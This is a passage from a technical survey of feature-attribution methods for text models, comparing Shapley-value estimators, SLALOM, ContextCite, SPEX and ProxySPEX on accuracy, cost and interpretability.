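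For longer texts, Kernel SHAP runs the model on a random sample of versions, drawn with probabilities proportional to the weights, and solves the regression on that sample. In a 200-token text, about 17% of the draws contain either a single token or all tokens but one. That is about 860 of 5,000 draws, but only 400 such versions exist, so many of the draws are repeats. The SHAP library avoids these repeats by running every version of a given size once if the limit on model runs allows.

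The typical error of such estimates is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many model calls. For a given number of samples, the size of the error depends on how far the model is from linear. If the model is exactly linear in the presence of its tokens, the regression returns the exact Shapley values once the sampled versions are varied enough to determine every score.

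Kernel SHAP is more accurate if it also runs the complement of each sampled version, which contains exactly the tokens the version lacks. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Shapley values depend only on the difference between the outputs for a version and its complement. In the film review, if the outputs for "funny" and "warm, overlong" both rose by 1, no Shapley value would change. Running both versions removes this shared part from the regression.

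Paired sampling also accounts for some interactions without extra computation. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to Kernel SHAP's regression to estimate Shapley values more accurately. With 200 tokens, including every pair raises the number of terms from 201 to 20,101, and the computation needed to solve the regression grows with the square of the number of terms. But the paper proves that with paired sampling, ordinary Kernel SHAP gives the same Shapley estimates as the version with pairwise terms.

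### Estimators with proven error bounds

Kernel SHAP's sampling probabilities were a heuristic choice. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) replaces them with leverage scores, a standard measure of how much each row matters in a regression, and proves that a version with $|S|$ tokens has leverage score $1/\binom{n}{|S|}$. Sampling in proportion to these scores means picking a size between 1 and $n-1$ uniformly at random, then a random version of that size. For a 200-token text, this reduces the share of versions that keep only one token or delete only one from 17% to 1%.

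Their method, Leverage SHAP, needs a number of calls proportional to $n\log(n/\delta) + n/(\epsilon\delta)$ to guarantee, with probability $1-\delta$, that

$$\|\tilde\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

where $\tilde\phi$ contains the estimated Shapley values and $\gamma$ measures how badly the best additive fit misses the model's outputs. For the film review, $\gamma$ is 0.054. A guarantee without a term like $\gamma$ is probably out of reach, because estimating Shapley values to within a fixed percentage is NP-hard in general.

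Musco and Witter compared the methods on eight datasets, with ten calls per feature. On the hardest dataset, the typical error was about 34% of the size of the Shapley values for basic Kernel SHAP, 15% for the SHAP library's optimised version and 12% for Leverage SHAP (average squared errors of 0.118, 0.023 and 0.014, relative to the squared size of the Shapley values). Much of the improvement over basic Kernel SHAP comes from pairing, which alone cut Leverage SHAP's squared error to about a quarter or less. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, later proved error bounds for Kernel SHAP itself, so the lack of a guarantee is no longer a reason to avoid it.

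Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, use a second surrogate to reduce the sampling error. Shapley values are linear in the model, so for any function $g$,

$$\phi_i(f) = \phi_i(g) + \phi_i(f - g)$$

They fit $g$ to the sampled outputs, compute its Shapley values exactly and estimate only those of the remainder $f-g$ by sampling. If $g$ fits well, the remainder is small and so is the sampling error. Nobody has to read $g$, so it can be a large collection of decision trees, as long as its Shapley values are easy to compute.

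With 40 calls per feature, the tree version's average squared error was 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. Some of this advantage may come from the choice of explained models, since those on the datasets with 30 or more features were random forests, which trees can approximate well. But the tree version had about 30 times less error than Leverage SHAP on a small census dataset, where the explained model was a neural network.

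The tree version takes more computation to fit. To keep its estimates unbiased, it trains ten tree models, each on 90% of the samples, and corrects each using the samples it wasn't trained on. Training a single tree model on all the samples makes the method 2.6 to 9.9 times faster, but the error is typically 1.8 times larger. When the model being explained is slow to run, the extra fitting adds little to the total time.

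Fumagalli and colleagues tested several estimators with about 100 calls per feature, including on a text task with DistilBERT. Their own method, OddSHAP, uses trees to find important interactions among odd numbers of features, then fits a regression with only odd-order terms. Permutation sampling, the older approach, adds features in random orders and averages the changes. The table gives mean squared errors, which are on different scales for the two tasks.

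| Estimator | DistilBERT, 14 features | Crime data, 101 features |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.75 |
| Regression-adjusted | 0.000031 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.13 |

The text task is small enough to compute exactly with 16,384 calls, so it provides little evidence about which estimator would be best for a 200-token review.

Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, prove a bound with explicit constants. Their method needs at most

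$$\frac{4nD^*C^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

calls for the total error $\|\tilde\phi - \phi\|$ to stay below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. Here $C$ is the largest possible size of an output and $D^*$ is a constant, about 8.6 for the Shapley values of 200 tokens. If log odds lie between −5 and 5, a total error below 0.5 with 95% probability takes 2.5 million calls. The bound is this high because it covers the worst possible model. It shows that the cost need only grow in proportion to text length, but it's of little use for choosing a budget. The method's memory use also grows only in proportion to the number of features, which matters for data with millions of features but not for 200 tokens.

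Li and colleagues also found that pairing does not always help. Their estimator averages weighted outputs instead of solving a regression. For this type of estimator, pairing reduces the expected error if the product of the outputs for a version and its complement is positive on average. It can still help if that average is slightly negative, but it increases the error if the average is far enough below zero. If the complement always had exactly the opposite log odds, running it would provide no new information.

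### Networks that predict explanations

All these estimators start again for every text. Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert (2021), in *FastSHAP*, instead train a second neural network to output Shapley values in a single forward pass. Its training objective, which *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) writes out, is Kernel SHAP's regression averaged over many inputs:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_S \Bigl(f_x(S) - f_x(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} g_i(x;\theta)\Bigr)^2$$

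Here $f_x(S)$ is the explained model's output for input $x$ with only the features in $S$ present, and $g_i(x;\theta)$ is the score that the network with weights $\theta$ gives feature $i$. Training requires the explained model's outputs on many altered inputs, but no known Shapley values.

*Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) trains its network on explanations computed in advance. The network then explains a text in under 50 milliseconds, about 40 to 60 times faster than Kernel SHAP with 200 samples and 400 to 600 times faster than with 2,000. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.61 on Yelp reviews and 0.42 on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The reference scores were sampling estimates, because computing exact Shapley values was infeasible, so part of the disagreement may be due to noise in the reference.

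Computing 10,000 training explanations takes as much computation as explaining 10,000 texts directly with the same method. The network therefore saves time only if it explains more than 10,000 further texts, and a new version of the explained model may require new training. The paper reports that its network transfers to other domains, which would let the same training serve more texts. The network suits a service that explains every prediction of a stable model, but not a researcher who wants to understand a few predictions of many models.

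### SLALOM's two fitting algorithms

Leemann and colleagues fit SLALOM with one of two algorithms, which differ in both the texts they run and the way they find the scores. SLALOM-eff, the default, is the faster:

1. Draw 5,000 random sequences of two tokens from the distinct tokens of the text.
2. Run the model on each sequence once and store the log odds.
3. Start with all value and importance scores at zero.
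4. Repeatedly take a small random batch of sequences, compute SLALOM's mean squared error on it, and adjust all the scores slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
5. Subtract the mean from the importance scores so that they sum to zero.

With 200 distinct tokens, each appears about 50 times. The explained model runs only in step 2, and step 4 computes gradients only for SLALOM.

SLALOM-fidel instead deletes up to five random tokens from the full text, much as LIME does. It then alternates between the two kinds of scores. With the importance scores fixed, SLALOM's output is a weighted sum of the value scores, so ordinary least squares finds the best values. With the values fixed, the algorithm rewrites the condition that SLALOM's output for a text $t$ should equal the model's output $F$ as

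$$\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}\,\bigl(v(t_j) - F\bigr) = 0$$

This is linear in the unknowns $e^{s(t_j)}$, so it leads to another least-squares problem. The unknowns must be positive, and a lower limit on their sum rules out the trivial solution in which they are all zero.

The two steps minimise slightly different errors. The left side of the equation is SLALOM's error multiplied by the sum of $e^{s(t_j)}$ over the tokens in the text, so the importance step gives more weight to texts that keep their important tokens. This step can therefore increase the mean squared error that the value step reduced. With at most five deletions from a long text, the sum usually changes little, so the effect should be small.

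SLALOM-fidel also has difficulty separating value from importance, because it is fitted mostly to the effects of deleting a few tokens. Suppose a long text has log odds of 1. Deleting a token with a value of 3 and 1% of the weight lowers the output by 0.020, as does deleting a token with a value of 5 and 0.5% of the weight. This difficulty may be why SLALOM-fidel's value scores agreed less well with the Naive Bayes weights than SLALOM-eff's did. SLALOM-fidel can still predict the effects of deletions accurately. When Leemann and colleagues deleted up to ten tokens, its mean squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

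### Measured run times

Leemann and colleagues measured how many seconds each method took to explain one classification by a six-layer DistilBERT on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor.

| Method | 1,000 samples | 5,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 2.35 | 11.56 | 23.08 |
| LIME | 0.80 | 3.93 | 8.04 |
| SLALOM-fidel | 0.74 | 3.77 | 7.95 |
| SLALOM-eff | 0.42 | 2.03 | 4.13 |
| LRP | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
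| Integrated Gradients | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last three methods don't sample altered texts, so their times don't depend on the number of samples. At 5,000 samples, SLALOM-eff is nearly six times as fast as SHAP and twice as fast as LIME, but takes about 200 times as long as computing a gradient.

The fast methods differ greatly in quality. In one test, Leemann and colleagues delete the highest-scoring tokens first and measure how far the prediction falls, where a larger fall is better. On film reviews, gradients averaged 0.16, LRP 0.85 and SHAP 0.87. LRP ranks tokens almost as well as SHAP on this test and takes a tiny fraction of the time. However, someone has to adapt LRP to each architecture, and it doesn't explicitly predict the model's output on altered texts.

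On BLOOM-7B, SLALOM-eff was 25 times as fast as LIME, compared with twice as fast on DistilBERT. With 1,000 samples, SHAP took 25.04 seconds, LIME 15.73 and SLALOM-eff 0.62, while Integrated Gradients took 0.29 and a gradient 0.06.

Leemann and colleagues attribute the saving to shorter inputs, and the figures support this. SLALOM-fidel, which uses nearly full-length texts, takes about as long as LIME. BLOOM-7B has roughly 100 times as many parameters as DistilBERT, yet SLALOM-eff took only 1.5 times as long on it. Most of SLALOM-eff's time on DistilBERT must therefore go to overhead rather than running the network. On a large model, running the network takes most of the time, so two-token inputs save far more.

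SLALOM-eff may also need fewer samples. In another deletion test, on texts averaging 200 tokens, SHAP scored 0.914 with its automatic sample size.

| SLALOM samples | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.924 |
| 1,000 | 0.924 |
| 2,000 | 0.935 |
| 5,000 | 0.939 |
| 10,000 | 0.939 |

SHAP and 500-sample SLALOM are effectively tied, since each result has an uncertainty of about 0.01. SHAP's automatic setting uses about 2,450 samples at this length, roughly five times as many. The test depends only on how a method ranks the tokens, so it doesn't show that 500 samples are enough to estimate SLALOM's two scores accurately.

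### What two-token texts leave out

SLALOM-eff never runs the model on the text it explains. It estimates each token's scores from fragments such as "overlong somehow" and assumes the same scores apply when the token appears among 200 others. This assumption holds if the model is a SLALOM. Otherwise, the model may treat a fragment very differently from a review, especially if it was trained only on full reviews.

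Random pairs also break up phrases. With 200 distinct tokens there are about 40,000 ordered pairs, so 5,000 samples have only about a 12% chance of including "not bad" in that order. SLALOM-fidel deletes so few tokens that "not" and "bad" nearly always stay together. It can't represent their interaction either, but its scores can reflect the effect the two words have in this review.

Using fragments did not consistently worsen results in the deletion tests. On film reviews, SLALOM-eff scored lower than SLALOM-fidel for GPT-2, 0.78 against 0.84. But on Yelp reviews it scored higher on average across the three models, 0.80 against 0.69.

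The saving also shrinks when a classifier needs instructions. When Leemann and colleagues applied SLALOM-eff to GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, every call included about 50 words of instructions. Replacing a 200-word review with two words reduces the text the model must process from about 250 words to about 52, unless the provider caches the instructions.

One safeguard that takes little compute is to check the fitted scores on copies of the full text with a few tokens deleted at random. For a 200-token text, 100 such checks would raise the number of tokens SLALOM-eff processes from 10,000 to about 30,000, still far below LIME's 500,000.

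## Sparse and interaction surrogates for large language models

By default, LIME runs a model 5,000 times to explain one text, and prompts for large language models are often much longer than a film review. But if only a few sentences of a prompt affect the response, a surrogate can identify them with a few dozen calls to the model. A similar assumption makes it feasible to model interactions. A long text has too many combinations of words to estimate an effect for each, but a surrogate can include the combinations that matter if there are few of them.

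### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, look for the parts of a prompt that caused a language model to write a particular statement. In one example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. The method has four steps:

1. Make 32 versions of the text, keeping or deleting each sentence at random with equal probability.
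2. Run the model on each version, followed by the question and the original response, and record the probability it gives to the statement.
3. Convert each probability to log odds.
4. Fit a sparse linear surrogate to the log odds with the lasso.

The weights are the sentences' scores. In the example, two sentences were mainly responsible for the response, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each one, so a linear surrogate fitted well.

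Ordinary least squares can't determine 98 weights from 32 outputs, but the lasso can find them if few are non-zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a result that the number of versions needed is proportional to $k \log d$, where $d$ is the number of sentences and $k$ the number that affect the statement. To check that $k$ is small, they deleted sentences one at a time and counted those whose deletion changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more. The count was often small even for long texts, although it leaves out any sentence whose information appears elsewhere.

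ContextCite's evaluation used question-answering and summarisation datasets, with up to 1,000 examples from each. The texts averaged 32 to 166 sentences, depending on the dataset. The main test makes new random deletions, adds up the weights of the remaining sentences, and measures the rank correlation between these sums and the model's actual probabilities. With 32 versions, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning for Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini. Using up to 256 versions improved it further. On Llama-3-70B, 32 versions were again enough to beat the alternatives.

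In another test, the researchers planted an instruction in the text that changed the model's response, so they knew the correct attribution. ContextCite gave this instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time. In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, not to the planted instruction. This attribution may have been correct, because the model refused to discuss that topic even without the planted instruction.

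Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that the method takes 32 times as much computation as generating the response. The calls can run in parallel, and their results can be reused for every statement in the response.

### Do additive surrogates suit transformers after all?

ContextCite is an additive surrogate that works on transformers, although Leemann and colleagues argue that additive surrogates suit transformers poorly. Their impossibility theorem concerns exact matches on texts of varying length, while ContextCite only has to describe the effects of deletions from one prompt, so the two results are compatible.

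Using sentences as units also keeps many interactions between words within a single unit. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored single words on the reading-comprehension dataset DROP, ContextCite still matched or beat the alternatives, but its rank correlations were lower than with sentences. They suggest that this may be because a statement depends on many words, which would make the weights less sparse, or because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

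Rank correlation is also a lenient test, since a surrogate whose predicted effects are all half their true size can still score perfectly. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) measured the share of output variance that a surrogate accounts for. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several documents, linear surrogates on sentences accounted for only 38% to 53% of the variance in Llama-3.2-3B's outputs. Unlike ContextCite, they replaced sentences with a placeholder and scored the whole response, but their result still shows that sentence-level effects can be far from additive.

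Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linear surrogates to fit poorly when sentences are redundant. Suppose two sentences both contain the answer, and the log odds of the response are 4 if at least one is present and −4 if neither is. The best linear fit gives each sentence a weight of 4 and has an offset of −2. It predicts that deleting one sentence from the full prompt lowers the log odds by 4, but the actual change is zero. Adding a term of −8 that applies only when both sentences are present makes the fit exact, with a weight of 8 for each sentence and an offset of −4.

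These results support a narrower claim than Leemann and colleagues make. A linear surrogate can identify the important sentences in one prompt and may accurately predict the effect of deleting sentences, but its accuracy depends on the prompt and must be measured.

### Polynomial surrogates

The number of possible interaction terms grows very quickly with text length. Twenty words have 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 subsets in total. With 200 words there are 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 triples. A polynomial surrogate limits the size of the combinations it includes:

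$$g(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S,\; |T| \le \ell} a_T$$

Here $S$ is the set of words kept, and $a_T$ is an effect that applies only when all the words in $T$ are present. The surrogate is linear when $\ell = 1$, and it can match any model on every version of the text when $\ell$ equals the number of words.

The table shows the terms for the three-word film review. The empty text's log odds are 0, so there is no offset.

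| Term | All orders | Up to pairs |
|---|---|---|
| funny | 2.0 | 2.07 |
| warm | 1.6 | 1.67 |
| overlong | −2.0 | −1.93 |
| funny + warm | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| funny + overlong | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| warm + overlong | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| all three | −0.4 | – |

The pairwise version has a mean squared error of 0.003 over the eight texts, compared with 0.07 for the best linear fit. But it uses six numbers to describe eight outputs, so it hardly simplifies the model.

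The last column depends on two definitions. The first is n-Shapley values, which Bordt and von Luxburg introduced in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, where n is the size of the largest combination of features. They are ordinary Shapley values when n = 1 and give the full expansion when n equals the number of features. Dividing each interaction equally among its words always returns the ordinary Shapley values. For "funny", the Shapley value is 2.07 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.67.

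The second definition, *Faith-Shap* (2022), uses regression to choose the polynomial that fits best under Kernel SHAP's weights and constraints. The paper proves that no other weighted fit of this kind satisfies the interaction versions of four standard Shapley axioms. With $\ell = 1$, Faith-Shap also gives ordinary Shapley values. It agrees with n-Shapley values for three-word texts with interactions up to pairs, but the two generally differ on longer texts.

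Including more terms need not require many more model calls, because the number of calls the lasso needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate terms. For ContextCite's 98 sentences, adding all 4,753 pairs raises this logarithm from 4.6 to 8.5, so less than twice as many calls would be enough if the number of terms that matter stayed the same. Computation is the harder problem. The regression must include every candidate, and with triples and larger combinations there are soon too many to handle.

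### Finding interactions with SPEX

Kang and colleagues designed SPEX (Spectral Explainer) to find large interactions without listing the candidates. It writes the model's output as a Fourier expansion over sets of words:

$$f(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T)$$

The term for a combination $T$ contributes $F(T)$ if an even number of its words are present and $-F(T)$ if the number is odd. For the film review, the constant is 0.75. The coefficients are −0.85 for "funny", −0.65 for "warm", 0.85 for "overlong", −0.25 for "funny" with "warm", and 0.05 for each of the other three combinations.

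Each squared coefficient, except the constant's, is the amount that combination of words contributes to the variance across all versions of the text. In the example, the single words account for 96.4% of the variance, and adding the pair "funny" and "warm" raises this to 99.6%. Dropping the smallest coefficients therefore loses the least fidelity when all versions are weighted equally.

SPEX finds the large coefficients as follows:

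1. It runs the model on 256 versions of the text, chosen so that their Fourier transform sorts the coefficients into 256 groups and returns the sum of each group. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one.
2. It repeats this with certain words flipped in every version, so that kept words disappear and missing ones return. Flipping one word reverses the sign of every coefficient whose combination includes that word.
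3. It uses the pattern of sign changes to identify the combination behind a large sum. For example, if a sum reverses when "funny" or "warm" flips but not when any other word does, the coefficient belongs to that pair.
4. It estimates the coefficient, subtracts it from the other sums that contain it, and looks for more.

Flipping one word at a time would take 200 rounds for a 200-word text. SPEX instead flips sets of words chosen using an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communication, so it needs only 40 rounds plus one without flips. It runs all 41 rounds for each of three independent groupings, with 256 model calls per round, for a total of 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 calls, about six times LIME's default. For texts of up to 11 words, the same settings require 16,128 calls, although such texts have at most 2,048 versions.

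Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews classified by DistilBERT, and on DROP and HotpotQA with Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives the share of variance each surrogate accounted for on 10,000 new random versions of each text. The linear and pairwise surrogates weight all versions equally.

| Dataset and unit | Units per text | Linear | Pairs | SPEX | SPEX terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, words | 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 370 |
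| Reviews, words | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 150 |
| Reviews, words | 256–511 | 0.62 | – | 0.76 | 100 |
| Reviews, words | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | – | 0.71 | 82 |
| DROP, words | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 77 |
| DROP, words | 256–511 | 0.44 | – | 0.48 | 57 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 108 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 64–127 | 0.53 | – | 0.63 | 73 |

On reviews of 32 to 63 words, word pairs account for most of the improvement over a linear surrogate. HotpotQA questions with 8 to 15 sentences need larger combinations, and a polynomial with terms of up to four sentences reached a fit of 0.84, close to that of SPEX. SPEX's main advantage is that it still runs on texts for which the polynomial methods are too slow. On DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, however, more than 30,000 model calls improved the fit only from 0.44 to 0.48.

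Shapley values, used as a linear surrogate, did worse than a constant prediction in 11 of the 17 groups of texts tested. Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to texts that keep nearly all or nearly none of their words, while the test texts kept about half.

### Boosted trees as an intermediate surrogate

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of calls by also using the fact that when a combination of features has a large coefficient, smaller combinations within it usually do too. If "never fails" matters as a pair, for example, "never" or "fails" usually matters on its own. To test this, they took 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task and fitted SPEX until it accounted for more than 90% of the variance. They then removed one feature at a time from each combination with a large coefficient. On average, more than 80% of the resulting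 combinations also had large coefficients.

Decision trees are good at finding this kind of structure. A tree might first split the versions of the text by whether "never" is present, then split one branch by whether "fails" is present. ProxySPEX fits gradient-boosted trees, which are sums of many small trees, to the model's outputs for random versions of the text. It then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients.

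The conversion works upwards from the leaves. At a split on word $i$, let $v_0$ and $v_1$ be the coefficients of the same combination in the branches without and with the word. After merging the branches, the coefficient of that combination is $(v_0 + v_1)/2$, and the coefficient of the combination with $i$ added is $(v_0 - v_1)/2$. For example, a tree that outputs 2 if "funny" is present and 0 otherwise has a constant of 1 and a coefficient of −1 for "funny". ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients and can then refit them by regression. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' fidelity.

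The tests used $\alpha n \log_2 n$ calls for $n$ features, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 8. A 200-word text therefore needs about 3,100 to 12,200 calls. The data were reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA texts of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 words and image patches. The paper's main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters for the two question-answering tasks, but its appendix lists one with 3 billion.

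ProxySPEX accounted for roughly 15% to 25% more variance than a lasso without interactions, and it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. Because fitting the trees also takes time, it was only about three times as fast as SPEX on DistilBERT and five times as fast on the image model.

### Correcting the trees' errors

ProxySPEX returns the trees' interactions, which may differ from the model's. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ProxySHAP, which computes the trees' interactions exactly and adds a sampled estimate of the remaining error. This extends Witter and colleagues' correction for Shapley values to interactions.

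Thies and colleagues also made the conversion faster. A version of the text reaches a leaf only if it contains certain words and lacks certain others, and a formula gives that leaf's contribution to any interaction directly. The time per interaction grows with the number of nodes in the trees. The Fourier conversion can take time exponential in the trees' depth, so ProxySPEX must limit either the depth or the number of coefficients.

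The correction is less useful for interactions than for single features. Thies and colleagues prove that its variance for combinations of $k \ge 2$ features can grow like $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of samples. They recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of samples is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. For triples in a 200-word text, the second condition requires many more than 40,000 calls.

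Across 54 datasets of tables, text, images and graphs, ProxySHAP estimated interactions more accurately than ProxySPEX and an extension of Kernel SHAP, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the models explained on tables were boosted trees, which favours a tree surrogate, but ProxySHAP was also more accurate for transformers and other networks. In a test on the image-text model CLIP, with about 60 to 72 features, the correction took about ten times as long and did not improve the explanations.

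These error figures measure how close an estimated interaction is to its exact value, not how well the reported interactions predict the model's outputs. Even exact pairwise values can be a poor surrogate if the model depends on larger combinations.

### Piecewise linear surrogates

ProxySPEX uses its trees only as an intermediate step, but people can also read a nonlinear surrogate directly. HF-LIME, the piecewise linear method from *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, had on average a 64.8% lower root mean squared error than LIME across five tabular datasets, three types of classifier and six neighbourhood widths.

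Much of this gain comes from drawing the samples from a ball around the input. LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same sampling with a linear surrogate, had an error 47% lower than LIME's. The linear pieces cut the remaining error by about a third. For a random forest on wine data with a width of 0.5, the errors were 0.185 for LIME, 0.082 for LEMON and 0.030 for HF-LIME. LEMON had a lower error than HF-LIME in 2 of the 90 combinations of dataset, classifier and width.

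The datasets had only 9 to 32 features, so the results can't show whether the method would work on long prompts. Linear pieces also solve a different problem from interaction terms, because they fit curved responses to continuous features. A word is either present or absent, so on text any gain over a linear surrogate has to come from interactions.

### When sparsity guarantees recovery

For one prompt with $n$ features switched on and off, any model can be written exactly as a polynomial whose terms can involve any number of those features. If the method replaces words with placeholders instead of deleting them, the text's length also stays fixed, and Leemann and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply. Making all $2^n$ calls would therefore recover every term, but with fewer calls, recovery depends on the trained model having few terms with large coefficients.

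Evidence that trained models have only a few large terms is encouraging but comes mostly from small models. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of interactions in language models are relatively large. SPEX's results on DROP are less encouraging because they leave half of the variance unexplained. Either many small terms account for that half, or SPEX fails to find some of the large ones.

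The $k \log d$ result applies to ContextCite if the log odds are a sum over a few sentences, possibly with noise. Interactions that the linear surrogate can't represent act as further noise. The lasso penalty shrinks the weights, so the lasso may find the right sentences but underestimate their effects. Refitting by least squares on only the selected sentences, as LIME does with its selected words, would remove this shrinkage.

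The number of calls must still grow with the number of relevant features. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) also fits a regression surrogate to language models, using a number of samples that grows logarithmically with the number of features. Without sparsity or some other strong structure, no method can determine 500 independent weights from 100 outputs.

SPEX is guaranteed to identify a combination correctly if the number of words in it plus the number of wrong signs is at most 5. It can therefore tolerate up to three wrong signs for a pair of words, but none for a combination of five. In practice, SPEX uses a decoder that can sometimes correct more errors. The guarantee applies to a single coefficient whose sum contains no other large coefficient, and Kang and colleagues leave a full analysis to future work.

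They chose the Fourier expansion partly because it limits the effect of noise. A five-word term in the polynomial expansion adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so if the errors in those outputs are independent, the term's error is about 5.7 times as large as the error in a single output. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all versions, which reduces such errors.

ProxySPEX has no comparable guarantee, and it can fail even when the function is sparse. Suppose the output depends only on whether exactly one of two words is present. Neither word has an effect on average, so splitting on either one alone doesn't improve a tree's fit. Butler and colleagues simulated a function made of ten random combinations of five features, with no smaller effects, and boosted trees did poorly on it. SPEX would be a better choice for such a function, since it doesn't rely on smaller combinations to find larger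 ones.

### Reading a list of interactions

SPEX returned between 36 and 370 terms on average, depending on the dataset and text length, and ProxySPEX keeps about 200. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, people had trouble predicting the output of a model with only eight visible weights. Nobody could simulate surrogates this large by hand, although each term has a well-defined effect on the output.

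Fourier terms are also hard to understand individually. The coefficient of −0.25 for "funny" with "warm" lowers the output by 0.25 if both words or neither are present and raises it by 0.25 if exactly one is. The polynomial form is easier to read because each term applies only when all its words are present. But a five-word Fourier term can expand into up to 32 polynomial terms, so a short Fourier list may become a long polynomial one.

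Software can answer some questions about a surrogate without anyone reading its list of terms. If the surrogate is linear, sorting its weights is enough to find the ten words whose deletion would change the output most, but with interactions, the best set may not be the ten words with the largest individual effects. Butler and colleagues pass their surrogate to an integer programming solver, which finds the best set in negligible time compared with running the language model. On their datasets, deleting the features the solver selected changed the output more than deleting those a lasso selected.

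People can also look at only the largest interactions. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. They asked whether it is true that you should not pull the lever, and the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem.

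A few large terms can suggest what to test, even though they don't describe the whole surrogate. Llama-3.2-3B answered the same question correctly only 11.8% of the time. The last sentence of the story mentions that you haven't stretched and might strain yourself, which is another reason not to pull the lever, so it should have helped the model answer correctly. But SPEX assigned negative effects to many words in that sentence, and when Kang and colleagues removed it, accuracy rose to 20.8%.

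## How existing methods trade the requirements off

No existing method meets all four requirements for every model. In the table below, "simplified transformers" are the transformers in Leemann and colleagues' impossibility theorem, which have neither position embeddings nor a distinct start token. The efficiency figures are for one text of 200 distinct tokens.

| Method | Interpretability | Learnability | Recovery | Efficiency |
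|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Hundreds of slopes per token, condensed into one score | ReLU networks: yes; simplified transformers: no | Linear models with continuous inputs | One forward and one backward pass |
| LIME | One weight per word | ReLU networks: yes; simplified transformers: no | Linear models with on/off inputs | 5,000 calls |
| Kernel SHAP | One score per token, easily mistaken for a deletion effect | ReLU networks: yes; simplified transformers: no | Additive models, apart from constants | About 2,450 calls |
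| Additive surrogates | One weight per token and position | ReLU networks: yes; simplified transformers: no | Additive models, if the data cover every token and position | At least one call per weight |
| SLALOM | Two scores per token, which people must read together | Transformers: yes; models that add up word weights: no | SLALOMs, unless constant | 5,000 calls, on two tokens or nearly the full text |
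| Sparse interaction surrogates | Dozens to hundreds of terms | Any architecture on one text, if few terms are large | Sparse functions, with partial guarantees | About 3,100 to 31,500 calls |
| Relevance propagation (LRP) | One score per token | No surrogate to learn, but each operation in the architecture needs a rule | Contributions in linear models, for some networks | One forward and one backward pass |

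These differences matter because the methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Predicting the effect of removed tokens

Leemann and colleagues' fidelity test deletes up to ten random tokens from a text. SLALOM's prediction is the difference between its outputs for the original and shortened texts, while the other methods' prediction is the sum of the deleted tokens' scores. SLALOM-fidel's mean squared error was up to 70% lower than that of LRP, the second-best method. The other methods' errors were close to LRP's, and Leemann and colleagues suggest that this may be the lowest error a linear surrogate can achieve.

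But SLALOM-fidel also had an advantage because its training texts, which lack up to five random tokens, were nearly the same kind as the test texts. LIME deletes anywhere from one word to all of them, so in a text of 200 distinct words, only about one in 20 of its altered texts has ten or fewer deletions. SLALOM-eff has the same form but learns from two-token texts, and it did no better than LRP, so the form alone can't explain the result.

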